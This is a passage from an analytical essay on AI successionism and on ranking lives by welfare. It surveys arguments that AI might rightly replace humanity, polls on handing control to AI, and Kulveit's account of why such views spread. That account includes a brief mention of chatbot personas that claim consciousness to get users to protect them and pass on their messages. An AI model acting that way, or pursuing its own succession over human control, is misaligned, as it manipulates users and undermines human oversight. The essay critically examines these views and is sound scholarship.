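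In their reply, *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça say that people can work to prevent extinction and prepare successors at the same time. They stress that they do not see human imperfection as a reason to hasten the end of humanity. They also suggest hybrid successors that combine electronics with brain organoids, small clusters of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory.

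They are right that the two projects are compatible in principle, though both would draw on the same money and researchers. Erler has the stronger argument about consciousness. The most persuasive use for unconscious robots is to bring back conscious life, which makes them valuable as a seed bank is. The proposal for hybrids also makes most sense if consciousness is worth considerable effort to preserve.

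### Keeping what already has value

There might be reason to keep humanity even if its successors were certain to be conscious and happier than people. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the Canadian political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people should have a bias in favour of existing valuable things. For example, a library has reason not to destroy a good medieval manuscript to make room for a slightly better one. On Cohen's view, someone who would always make the swap cares about the amount of value in the world but does not properly value the manuscript. A large enough gain could still outweigh the bias.

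The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler also connects valuing something with wanting it to last. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that everyone becomes infertile, so the people now alive will be the last. Nobody dies early, but he thinks many activities would come to seem pointless, including the search for a cure for cancer. If he is right, extinction would not have the "comparatively low cost" that Shiller's argument requires, even if it were gradual and peaceful.

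John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* uses the same idea to argue for creating artificial beings. Danaher follows Scheffler in calling the lives that continue after our own deaths a "collective afterlife", and argues that artificial offspring could provide one and make human lives more meaningful. Artificial offspring would give meaning to some projects more than others. A historian might welcome artificial readers, but a cancer researcher's work would lose its purpose if none of her successors had bodies that could get cancer.

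In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that this gives people a reason to ensure its survival. This reason does not depend on the total welfare of future people. Someone who values a language, for example, wants people to go on speaking it, but does not have to want as many languages as possible. Humanity's value would likewise be a reason to preserve it, but not a reason to create new kinds of mind.

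A visitor from another planet could also see reason to preserve humanity, so these arguments do not depend on loyalty to one's own kind. They would also justify preserving artificial minds, once such minds existed and had value. Their weakness is that they do little to establish how many humans there should be. Shiller can answer that a small community would preserve the species, just as a few thousand speakers can keep a language alive. He would then have to give up extinction but could keep most of his proposal.

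### Barnett's case for speed

Concern for existing people can also be a reason to build AI faster. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) answers an argument from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom reasoned that a civilisation spread through space could contain more than 10^23 human lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving billions of people through faster technology.

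Barnett replies that this is true of an asteroid, which might leave no intelligent life behind, but not of AI. If AIs killed everyone, it would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the AIs could go on to build a civilisation and settle space, so the vast future would still happen. He concludes that people should weigh the risk to those eight billion against the lives that AI could save through medicine. He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point.

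Both judgements hold under a rough calculation. Reducing the risk to eight billion people by ten percentage points saves 800 million lives on average, and a one-point reduction saves 80 million. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so AI could have prevented up to 60 million deaths during a one-year delay and up to 600 million during a ten-year delay. The ten-year figure is lower than the "nearly a billion" that Barnett mentions, but the difference doesn't change his conclusion. On these figures, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.075 points.

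Barnett's argument is about saving people, but his answer to Bostrom works only if the AI civilisation would have value of its own. If the AIs felt nothing, the vast future would lack that value and Bostrom's argument would apply again. Barnett thinks this worry rests on an unjustified belief that biological matter is special. Alexander's version of the worry does not depend on that belief, because he asks which kinds of information processing produce experience, whatever they run on. Barnett also replies that a delay would have to change the distant future permanently and predictably, and that nobody can show it would. That is a fair challenge, but it does not address the case for a delay that protects people now alive.

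He also believes that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would barely reduce it, because societies have made cars, planes and anaesthesia safer by using them widely and fixing what went wrong. This method has worked well for accidents that leave most of humanity alive, since investigators can learn from a plane crash and change the next plane. It would fail if an AI killed everyone, because nobody would be left to fix what went wrong.

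## How widely these views are held, and why they spread

There seems to be no sound survey of whether AI researchers would find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. In the best-known survey of the field, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of them put it above 10%. These estimates don't show whether a researcher would dread or welcome that outcome. Respondents also judged how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad result, but they could not indicate that they thought extinction would be bad for humans and good for the universe.

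People sometimes claim online that 5 to 10% of AI developers would accept being replaced. One commenter used the figure in a rhetorical question, during an argument about Page's quarrel with Musk, and gave no source. The figure does not seem to come from a survey. It may be a garbled version of a result from the researcher survey, in which the median respondent put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Someone could easily have mistaken that probability for the share of researchers who would accept extinction. This is only a conjecture, but the claim about developers is a guess in any case. The Worthy Successor symposium is not a reliable measure of how common the view is either, because its organiser chose the guests.

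### What the public thinks

Polls of the general public have come closer to the question, though most have asked about related ones. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people in Germany rated statements about what AI might do within ten years, on scales from −100% to +100%. They gave an average rating of −43.4% (a score on the scale, not the share of people who object) when asked how positive or negative it would be if AI "destroys humanity". That is oddly mild. They gave worse ratings to AI that makes political decisions (−50.2%) and AI that reduces the need for personal relationships (−48.6%), though few people would really consider a reduced need for relationships worse than human extinction. On balance they thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity, so many may not have taken the statement seriously.

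Americans mostly reject even legal rights for AI. The Lion's *Poll* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 2,585 people by Noble Predictive Insights. Among registered voters, 77% said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Support for rights was higher among respondents aged 18 to 29, at 21%. People can want rights for AI without wanting it to replace humans, so support for replacement is probably lower than support for rights.

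Handing over control to AI may be more popular. Beliefnet describes a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by the polling company Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. It found that 41% supported giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions, and 35% supported giving one control of the world's largest militaries. Torres claims that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want a superintelligence to take over. That claim is rhetorical, and the survey is some evidence against it. But it is easy to agree to a one-line proposal when nobody has described what life would be like afterward.

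Describing an AI future in more detail doesn't seem to win support for handover. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) discusses a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the AI utopias imagined in Silicon Valley. She reports that Americans do not find these futures desirable. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This suggests that they don't want humanity to go extinct, but the poll did not ask whether good enough successors would change their minds.

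### How people judge extinction

The most useful experiment on that point, though it does not mention AI, is in "The Psychology of Existential Risk" (2019). The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. In his own version, Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was far greater, because only extinction destroys the whole human future.

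Most participants disagreed with him. They thought extinction was bad and that people should prevent it, but only about 23% of the British sample judged the second difference to be greater. The others seem to have focused on the deaths, most of which the first catastrophe already causes. The share who judged the second difference to be greater rose to nearly half when the catastrophe sterilised people and killed nobody, and to about 77% when participants learned that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and very good future.

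This result could support either side of the argument about succession. It suggests that people care a great deal about the future once they think about it, and so would mind losing it. But if they care about the future being good, a successionist can promise them a good future with machines in it. The participants imagined a utopia for humans, so separating the two readings would take a version of the experiment in which everyone dies and happy AIs inherit the Earth.

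### Kulveit's account of the appeal

If these views are rare among the public, their appeal to people who work on AI may need a special explanation. Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, proposed one in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), which considers why such ideas might spread whether or not they are true.

He starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Errors can also arise when two of a person's own beliefs lead to conflicting predictions. People feel this conflict as discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. If many people share the same discomfort, an idea that removes it has an advantage over competing ideas. Nobody has to design such an idea, because people recombine old ideas in conversation and in print, and although most of the combinations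 fail, a few catch on.

Kulveit lists five sources of tension around AI and groups the ideas that relieve them by what those ideas do. He does not match the ideas to the tensions one by one, but some pairs are fairly natural.

| Source of tension | Idea that relieves it |
|---|---|
| Developers see themselves as good people, yet speed up a technology they know may be dangerous | AIs are humanity's children, or conscious beings with a claim to the future, so building them is heroic |
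| People grieve in advance for a world where their skills and choices matter less | Obsolescence is destiny, not defeat |
| A future empty of all value is dreadful to think about | Humans are cruel and irrational, so losing them would matter less |
| People want to be on the winning side of history | Replacement is inevitable, and the strong rightly replace the weak |
| Technology has usually made life better, which is hard to square with warnings about AI | Succession is the next stage of progress |

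Hans Moravec fits this pattern well. In a passage Kulveit quotes, he says he was "not as alarmed as many" about future machines because he compared them to children. Kulveit links the idea that the strong replace the weak to the Italian Futurists, who celebrated speed and power, and to the investor Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" borrows from a Futurist manifesto.

Kulveit adds that chatbots can now spread ideas too. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious may persuade users to protect it and pass on its messages. AI companies push against this because they want their products to seem harmless. He expects chatbots to favour mild versions of successionism, with talk of "partnership" or "cosmic evolution", and says the overall effect is unclear.

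Kulveit says that the tension grows as human-level AI gets closer, and that it is strongest among people who are socially close to those building it. If he is right, successionism should be more common inside AI companies than outside them, and most common among employees who take the dangers seriously. A survey of AI company employees could test this. The history fits his account less well, since Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when human-level AI seemed far away.

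It is also unclear why the tension should produce successionism in particular. Kulveit accepts that a developer could relieve it by thinking that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first, and he considers successionism one of the less common results. Teslo's account of an interview with Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, describes another response. Lin expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. He said that people should be angry at him, but that he lives in a bubble and "won't meet those people". Distance from the people affected was apparently enough to relieve the tension for him, without a belief that AI deserves the future.

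Some readers doubted that successionists feel this tension. In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, one suggested that most successionists never seriously consider the dangers because they assume progress is good. If so, the belief in progress, which Kulveit lists as the fifth source of tension, would instead keep many of them from feeling any. Another commenter, who defended a form of successionism, said he didn't work in AI and so had no guilt to ease. He argued that humans will eventually find a way to destroy themselves, and that powerful AI would at least leave one kind of intelligence alive.

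### Religion and ownership

Sigal Samuel, who reported on the symposium for Vox, traces the pattern to religious stories of ascent, which it often closely resembles. The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin taught that evolution was leading towards an "Omega Point", where minds would converge and unite with God. Verdon also sees the universe as moving towards higher intelligence, and Moravec's robot surgeon frees the mind from a mortal body.

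But in most religious stories of ascent, the believers themselves rise. Christians hope for their own resurrection, not for the creation of better people after their death. The comparison with religion explains the appeal of uploading and merging better than the appeal of a future in which all humans are dead. The martyr, or the parent who gives up everything for something greater, is a closer model for the appeal of that future.

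In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres criticise a group of overlapping movements that runs from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. They argue that these movements inspired the race to build human-level AI, that the race concentrates power, and that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid accountability. Torres adds that this community is tiny but has vastly disproportionate influence over everyone's future, and doubts that other people would accept its vision if they understood it better.

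Owners of AI companies have something to gain from parts of successionism. A company that sells automation benefits if the public believes that resistance is pointless. Owners benefit less obviously from the conclusion that AI should replace humanity. If AI takes over, it will control the data centres too, and shareholders will lose control along with everyone else. A businessman who cared only about money would do better to call AI a tool, because that implies its owners stay in control. Money probably explains more about how these ideas gained influence than about why anyone first believed them.

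### The objection to Kulveit

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed with Kulveit that the spread of ideas is a powerful and neglected force. But he thought it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate essays: a neutral one on how ideologies spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, then an account of why it appeals to people. He also thought someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety, and that Kulveit's essay could itself be an example of the AI safety movement developing a new weapon against its enemies.

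One commenter wondered whether believing that AI will almost certainly kill everyone might be comfortable, because further bad news hardly hurts and nobody has to feel that the fate of the world depends on whether they personally try hard enough. Another mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling they have a secret and hugely important insight.

Kulveit accepted part of this. He said he had similar concerns about the belief in doom and had notes for an essay on it, but that others had already written about it. He said he had used a real case because readers tended to miss the point of purely abstract explanations. He thought any real case would have been controversial, because explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, but he agreed that he should have used several.

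His essay also makes some direct arguments in an appendix. One is that successionists defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if this supported the kind that will happen if nobody intervenes. Another is that AIs are already good at persuading people but haven't made much progress in moral philosophy, so an AI's success in convincing people of its worth is poor evidence that it has any. He also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. Ngo's complaint is therefore partly about the order of the essay, which matters because a reader who has just been told that a view is a coping mechanism is unlikely to give it a fair hearing.

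One critic thought that many successionists had simply reasoned their way to their view. Kulveit replied that ethics and forecasting are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything. He said that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he discusses, and that competent philosophers who examine the reasons see clear mistakes. At least one philosopher, Derek Shiller, has defended replacement, and his argument is careful. More importantly, Kulveit's reply depends on the arguments being bad, and he needs to show that they are before he can use psychology to explain why people accept them anyway.

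### What the causes of a belief can show

Learning why people believe something can change how much their agreement counts as evidence. Suppose a woman gives successionism a 20% chance of being right, then learns that many AI developers believe it. If developers were twice as likely to believe it when it was right as when it was wrong, she should raise her estimate to about 33%. But she should stay at 20% if their need for comfort made them equally likely to believe it whether or not it was right.

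It also would not show her that they were wrong. If one of them gives her an argument, she has to examine its premises, which are no weaker just because the developer finds the conclusion comforting. A homeowner who cannot afford repairs has a motive to believe that his roof is sound, so his confidence is weak evidence that it is, but his motive does not make a surveyor's report any less reliable.

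The same test applies to people who want humanity to survive. Metzinger's imaginary superintelligence dismisses their wish as an evolved "existence bias". If a convenient origin were enough to refute a belief, it would refute the case for humanity as well as the case against it. Kulveit's advice is more useful as a check on oneself. He suggests that people pause when they meet an elegant answer to their worries about AI, especially one that makes them the hero.

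Public opinion matters to whether replacing humanity would be permissible, though neither the popularity of these views nor the psychology behind them can settle whether it would be good. Shiller and Sutton both want any replacement to be voluntary, so if most people refused in a survey, that would be a reason not to go ahead by their own standards.

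## Ranking lives by what they contain

The argument for replacing humans with happier machines rests on comparing lives by how much welfare they contain. Philosophers have long compared humans and animals in the same way, usually in humanity's favour. On this view, equal welfare counts equally, but a human life usually contains more of it, so a human death is usually the greater loss. In the formula *w* × *h*, the weight of moral status (*w*) is 1 for everyone, so any difference comes from the welfare lost (*h*).

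This defence of human priority does not rely on species membership, so a human with a mouse's prospects would rank no higher than the mouse. Whether the defence works depends on what lives contain and whether anyone can compare their contents.

### Mill's competent judges

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had complained that a theory which makes pleasure the only good is fit for pigs. Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as in amount. His test for which of two pleasures is better was to ask people who have experienced and can appreciate both. If almost all of them prefer one, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, that one is higher in quality.

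Mill believed that such judges choose a way of life that uses their higher faculties, such as intellect and imagination. He thought few people would agree to become an animal in return for all of that animal's pleasures. He accepted that a being with higher faculties is harder to satisfy, but said that his critics were confusing happiness with contentment. A pig is easily contented because it wants little. Mill therefore thought it "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied".

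The philosopher Michael Hauskeller finds the first part of this reply plausible. Humans need specifically human pleasures and would become bored and depressed without them, and Mill can say so while still believing that pleasure is the only good. But this shows only that a pig's life would be bad for a human, not that a pig gets less out of its life than a human gets out of a human one.

Mill wrote that a pig would disagree with him only because it knows just its own side of the question. His human judges have the same limitation. They have eaten and lain in the sun, but only as humans, and they don't know what a truffle smells like to a pig. In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer tried to avoid this problem by imagining someone who lives as a horse, then as a human, and then enters a third state in which she remembers exactly what both were like. He expected her to prefer the life with more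 self-awareness and a wider range of experience. But she has to compare the two lives using memory and reasoning, and a judge with those faculties may be biased towards the life that has them.

A refusal to swap lives is weak evidence. Most people would also refuse to swap with a happier stranger, because they would lose their children and friends.

Mill's phrase "any amount" matters when the amounts of pleasure are large. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul waiting to be born, which can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster that feels mild pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If pleasures simply add up, a long enough oyster life is the better choice, but on Mill's test Haydn's life is better however long the oyster lives.

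In *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, the American philosopher Jeff McMahan (2015) rejects a harsher view, that an animal's pleasures are too low to matter at all, because small children enjoy much the same things, such as eating and playing. If those pleasures had no value, all that would matter for a toddler's welfare would be avoiding suffering and preparing for better pleasures later.

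### Plans for the future

For many years, Singer's case for ranking deaths relied on preferences. A woman saving for a house and hoping to see her daughter graduate wants things she can have only if she goes on living, and killing her thwarts all those desires. A fish struggling on a hook evidently wants the pain to stop, but Singer thought its struggle did not show that it preferred having a future to having none.

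This explains why many people think it worse to kill a person than a fish, even painlessly. It also fits the idea that ending someone's life wastes the effort she has already put into it. But it cannot fully explain why death is bad. McMahan (1992), in *Preferences, Death, and Killing*, calls the theory that it can the desire-based account, and examines it. One difficulty is that people who die also lose things they had not yet come to want. A teenager who would have fallen in love with the cello at thirty loses those years of music if she dies at fifteen, even though she has no wish to play. A depressed man with no plans loses a great deal by dying if he would have recovered in the spring.

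### What death takes away

The deprivation account explains these cases. It is a reply to the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it is absent and once it comes we no longer exist. *Death’s Badness and Time-Relativity* describes the reply that death can be bad for someone by depriving her of pleasures and other goods she would otherwise have had. Measuring the loss means comparing her life as it was with the life she would have led if she had not died then.

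Animals can lose a lot by this measure. McMahan notes that beef cattle can live for 30 to 35 years but farmers normally kill them at about three, so they lose around nine-tenths of their natural lifespan. Pigs can live for 15 years but usually die at about six months, and chickens can live for eight years but die before they are one. Even so, a human usually loses more years than these animals, and probably better ones, so the deprivation account generally supports giving humans priority.

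This account gives strange results at the beginning of life. The younger a being is, the more future it has to lose, so the worst time to die would be immediately after it began to exist. If human beings begin at conception, the account implies that a fertilised egg that dies a moment later suffers a greater misfortune than a woman who dies at twenty. Yet if something had destroyed the sperm and egg a moment before they joined, most people would see no significant loss.

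### Ties to a future self

Under McMahan's "time-relative interest account", how bad death is for a being depends on both the good it would have had and how strongly it is tied psychologically to its future self. These ties include memories, lasting character traits, and desires and intentions that persist over time. A newborn will remember nothing of today and has no plans for tomorrow, so in McMahan's view its death is only slightly worse than if it had never existed, even though a whole life lies ahead of it.

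The strength of a being's present interest in going on living can be written as:

interest = (*g*₁ × *c*₁) + (*g*₂ × *c*₂) + (*g*₃ × *c*₃) + …

Here *g*₁ is the good the being would have in the first year, and *c*₁ is the strength of its tie to itself in that year, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The same goes for later years. The numbers in the table are invented, because McMahan gives none. For simplicity, each being has one average tie for all its remaining years.

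| | Years lost | Welfare per year | Total welfare lost | Average tie | Loss on McMahan's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 30 | 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| Newborn | 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.05 | 40 |
| Dog | 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |

On the deprivation account, the newborn's death is the worst of the three, and the woman's is 12.5 times as bad as the dog's. Once the ties count, the woman's death is the worst, ten times as bad as the newborn's and a hundred times as bad as the dog's.

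Suppose the dog's tie is 0.4 instead of 0.1, perhaps because it recognises people after years apart and keeps its habits and attachments. Its loss rises to 16, and the woman's death is now only 25 times as bad as the dog's, even though the happiness each would have had is unchanged. Nobody knows how to measure these ties on a scale from 0 to 1, so the account supports the order of the three deaths much better than it supports any particular ratio.

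The same reasoning applies before birth. An early embryo has no psychology, so it has no tie to any future person. *Stacking time relative interests* (2019) explains that, on this account, death does not harm the embryo. This conflicts with the philosopher Don Marquis's argument that abortion is wrong because it takes away a valuable future. McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* also defends the view that a young adult's death is worse than a newborn's against objections from the philosopher Tim Campbell.

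### Pain now and happiness later

An animal's weak ties to its future make that future count for less, but they do not reduce its present pain. This gives some support to people who buy meat from humane farms because they think making an animal suffer is worse than killing it painlessly. McMahan tests the idea with two cases.

In the first, "Suffering Now", an animal has a condition that will soon kill it painlessly. Treatment would cause several days of moderate suffering, but the animal would then live five neutral years and ten happy ones. If the suffering amounts to 5 units and the happiness to 30, and the strength of the animal's ties to its future self is 0.9 for the coming days and 0.1 for the happy years, then multiplying by those ties gives 4.5 for the suffering and 3 for the happiness. It would therefore be better to let the animal die, though its life would have been well worth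 living.

The second case, "Suffering Later", reverses the order. The animal would have a few happy days, then five neutral years, then weeks of intense suffering before it died. With the same numbers, the happiness counts for 4.5 and the suffering for 3, so the account implies that the animal should be saved, even though its life would contain far more suffering than happiness. McMahan accepts that this is a counterexample to his account as it stands.

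The philosopher Elizabeth Harman had made a similar objection with a horse called Tommy. If Tommy has surgery now, he will suffer for two weeks and then live healthily for fifteen years. If he doesn't, he will be fine for five years, then suffer horribly for months and die. He should plainly have the surgery. McMahan replies that his account also supports the surgery, because Tommy will be alive in five years with or without it and will then have a strong interest in avoiding agony. In Suffering Later, however, the animal will have that interest only if someone saves its life.

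To answer his own counterexample, McMahan adds the familiar principle that people have reason not to create miserable beings but no reason to create happy ones. An animal that lives entirely in the present is no more connected to its future than a being that does not exist yet. The prospect of later misery is therefore a full-strength reason to let it die. Happiness can still make up for suffering within the same life, so it is also permissible to save the animal in Suffering Now.

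The repair works less well for animals with weak ties to their future. McMahan thinks it may still be better to let such an animal die in Suffering Now, a conclusion he calls implausible, "but not highly implausible". He also acknowledges that, under the repair, if an animal lives wholly in the present, even years of pure happiness ahead give nobody a reason to save it for its own sake. A weaker version of the principle, on which expected happiness is some reason to create a being, would restore a reason to save the animal, but would also give people some reason to create more happy animals.

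### How Rethink Priorities estimated welfare ranges

The dog's 4 units of welfare a year were a guess. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and funders, tried to find evidence for such comparisons in a project that the philosopher Bob Fischer led from 2021 to 2023. The researchers estimated each animal's welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have at a given time. For example, if a human's welfare can go from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5, the hen's welfare range is a tenth of the human's.

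Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* assumes that welfare consists only of experiences that feel good or bad, so a wider range means more intense pleasures and pains. No instrument measures that intensity. Even with humans, as *The Welfare Range Table* points out, researchers rely on behaviour, bodily changes and what people report. The team therefore worked in four steps:

1. They considered what feelings evolved to do. Feelings may mark things as good or bad, let an animal compare very different options, or help it learn.
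2. They listed traits that might go with doing these jobs in a richer way, such as having a self-concept, caring for young, or quickly dropping a habit that no longer brings a reward.
3. They searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits in 11 farmed species.
4. They turned the results into welfare ranges with several models and combined these in a computer simulation.

They then made two adjustments. One was for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do, which they judged partly from how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady. The other was for the chance that an animal feels nothing at all. These are some of the results, with a human's range as 1:

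| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The chicken's upper figure is more than 400 times its lower one, so the median alone deserves little trust. The researchers did not believe that bees have wider ranges than salmon, but they kept the result because they had no principled way to correct it. They suspected that carp and salmon scored lower than pigs and chickens mainly because scientists have studied the two fish less. They were more willing to commit to rough sizes, and gave a 65% chance that a vertebrate's range is within a factor of ten of a human's, assuming that the animal is sentient and that welfare is a matter of feelings.

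Oxford University Press published the project as a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, in 2024. According to the book's web page, there is no accepted method for comparing welfare between species. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method stayed the same. He summarizes the main result as showing that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than human ones.

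The averages changed in the book, to 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.24 for carp and 0.073 for black soldier flies. One reason may be the book's choice of models. In 2023 the team left out an "equality model", which gives every sentient animal the same range as a human, because critics could have accused them of biasing the results. The book gives that model a weight of 10%, with 60% for a model that adds up traits and 30% for one based on the nervous system. A 10% weight on a range of 1 guarantees an average of at least 0.1 for any animal that is certainly sentient.

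In mid-2025, Fischer wrote that Rethink Priorities now endorses only what is in the book, and he asked people to rely on orders of magnitude instead of precise figures. The group does not seem to have published new estimates since then.

### Traits or neurons

Fischer was replying to the blogger Vasco Grilo, who argues in *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (2025) that the 2023 method makes simple creatures' ranges too wide. One of its models counted 37 traits equally and left out brain size. An animal with a 12.5% chance of having just one of the traits would get a range of at least 0.125 ÷ 37, or about 0.003, before any adjustment for sentience. Rethink Priorities had also run two of its models on bacteria. Grilo combined the results with his own guess at the chance that bacteria are sentient and found that, because bacteria are so numerous, their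 possible welfare would far exceed humanity's. Fischer answered that the team did not intend the models to support conclusions about organisms so unlikely to be sentient.

To address this, Grilo combines the published figure with the animal's neuron count. A chicken has about 0.26% as many neurons as a human, so he multiplies the published 0.332 by 0.00256 and takes the square root. This gives 0.029, less than a tenth of the published figure.

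Fischer has said that giving neuron counts considerably more weight would not change the results much. He is right if one uses an ordinary average, since the average of 0.332 and 0.00256 is 0.167, only half the original. Fischer and Grilo get such different answers mostly because they combine the numbers differently. An ordinary average stays high as long as one plausible model gives a high figure, while one very low figure pulls the result down under Grilo's method.

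Neuron counts are also a problematic measure of feeling. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as a human, and most of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Anyone who ranks lives by neuron count would have to rank elephants above humans or explain which neurons matter.

### What a figure of 0.3 means for a chicken

A range of about 0.3 compares how good or bad a chicken and a human can feel at a single moment, after a deduction for the chance that chickens feel nothing. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. Over a whole life, duration matters too. If a chicken lives for eight years and a human for 80, a range of 0.332 gives the chicken about a thirtieth of the human's total capacity for welfare. Its death might count for less than a thirtieth of a human's if its ties to its future are weak.

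The figure is more useful for comparing improvements in welfare. Rethink Priorities illustrates this with hens that move from cages to a cage-free barn. Suppose a caged hen is halfway from neutral to the worst a hen can feel, and a hen in the barn is a quarter of the way. The move then improves her welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her range. If her range is 0.332 of a human's, and both species can feel as bad as they can feel good, a year out of the cage is worth 0.25 × 0.332, or about 0.083 of a year of healthy human life. About twelve hens would together gain as much in a year as one person gains from an extra healthy year.

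This result depends on several assumptions. According to Rethink Priorities, someone who thinks friendship and knowledge are good in themselves, apart from how they feel, might cut the hen's range by up to two-thirds. A two-thirds cut would raise the number of hens needed to about 36. Someone who thinks a human's welfare matters more than an equal amount of a hen's would need even more.

### Which species is the unit

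Even with the same evidence, the answer depends on whether the human's or the chicken's welfare range is the unit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's welfare range equals a human's and a 50% chance that it is only a thousandth as wide. If the human's range is fixed at 1, the chicken's average is (1 + 0.001) ÷ 2, or about 0.5, so a human counts for about two chickens. If the chicken's range is fixed at 1 instead, the human's average is (1 + 1,000) ÷ 2, so a human counts for about 500 chickens.

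In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, MichaelStJules (2024) notes that holding the value of human welfare fixed generally favours animals more than holding the value of an animal's welfare fixed. He thinks human welfare is the right one to fix, because people understand the value of welfare from their own experience. Someone who has burned her hand knows what that pain is like, so she can hold its value fixed and ask how a chicken's pain compares.

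This is a good reason if she is unsure only about what chickens feel. It is weaker if she is also unsure which theory of welfare is correct, because her own pain may then count for more on one theory than on another, so it is no longer a fixed unit. Rethink Priorities measures everything against humans, and its averages probably favour animals partly because of that choice and partly because of the evidence.

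### Whether intelligence deepens pain

Mill thought that higher faculties probably bring more acute suffering. They clearly do in some cases, as when a patient who understands a diagnosis dreads the next six months, or a prisoner is tormented by the thought of his family. But understanding can also make pain easier to bear. A woman getting an injection knows that it will help her and will be over in a moment, while a cat at the vet's doesn't. Pain may also take up the whole attention of an animal that has nothing else to think about.

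Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* concludes that some kinds of cognitive sophistication seem to go with more intense feeling and others with less. One of the models behind the 2023 estimates assumes that simpler minds feel things more intensely, which is why the pig's upper figure is above 1. A broad emotional life does seem to go with greater intensity, but an animal with fewer kinds of emotion could still feel them just as intensely as one with more.

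The philosopher Tatjana Višak argues in *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022) that sentient beings of different species have the same capacity for welfare, whatever their mental powers. One way to reach that conclusion is to measure each life against the best life possible for that individual. A dog with everything a dog could want would then fare as well as a person with everything a person could want. In a review of the book, Faria (2024) observes that people assume the opposite when they kill billions of animals for food or neglect them in floods and wildfires.

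Višak is right that nobody should simply assume a hierarchy, but a scale that gives every being's best possible life the top score has odd consequences. On that scale, if bees are sentient, a bee with all the nectar it needs is doing as well as the happiest human who ever lived. A parent could also ensure that a child fared perfectly by giving her a drug that left her able to enjoy only warmth and milk.

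### Ranking people and adding up animals

If lives rank by what they contain, human lives rank against one another too. Mill accepted this, placing Socrates dissatisfied above a fool satisfied. On McMahan's account, using the same invented scale, a woman of 90 with two good years left at 10 units a year and a tie of 0.8 loses 2 × 10 × 0.8 = 16 by dying, compared with 400 for the woman of 30. A man with severe dementia might have five years left at 6 units a year and a tie of only 0.1. His loss would be 3, which is less than the dog's 4.

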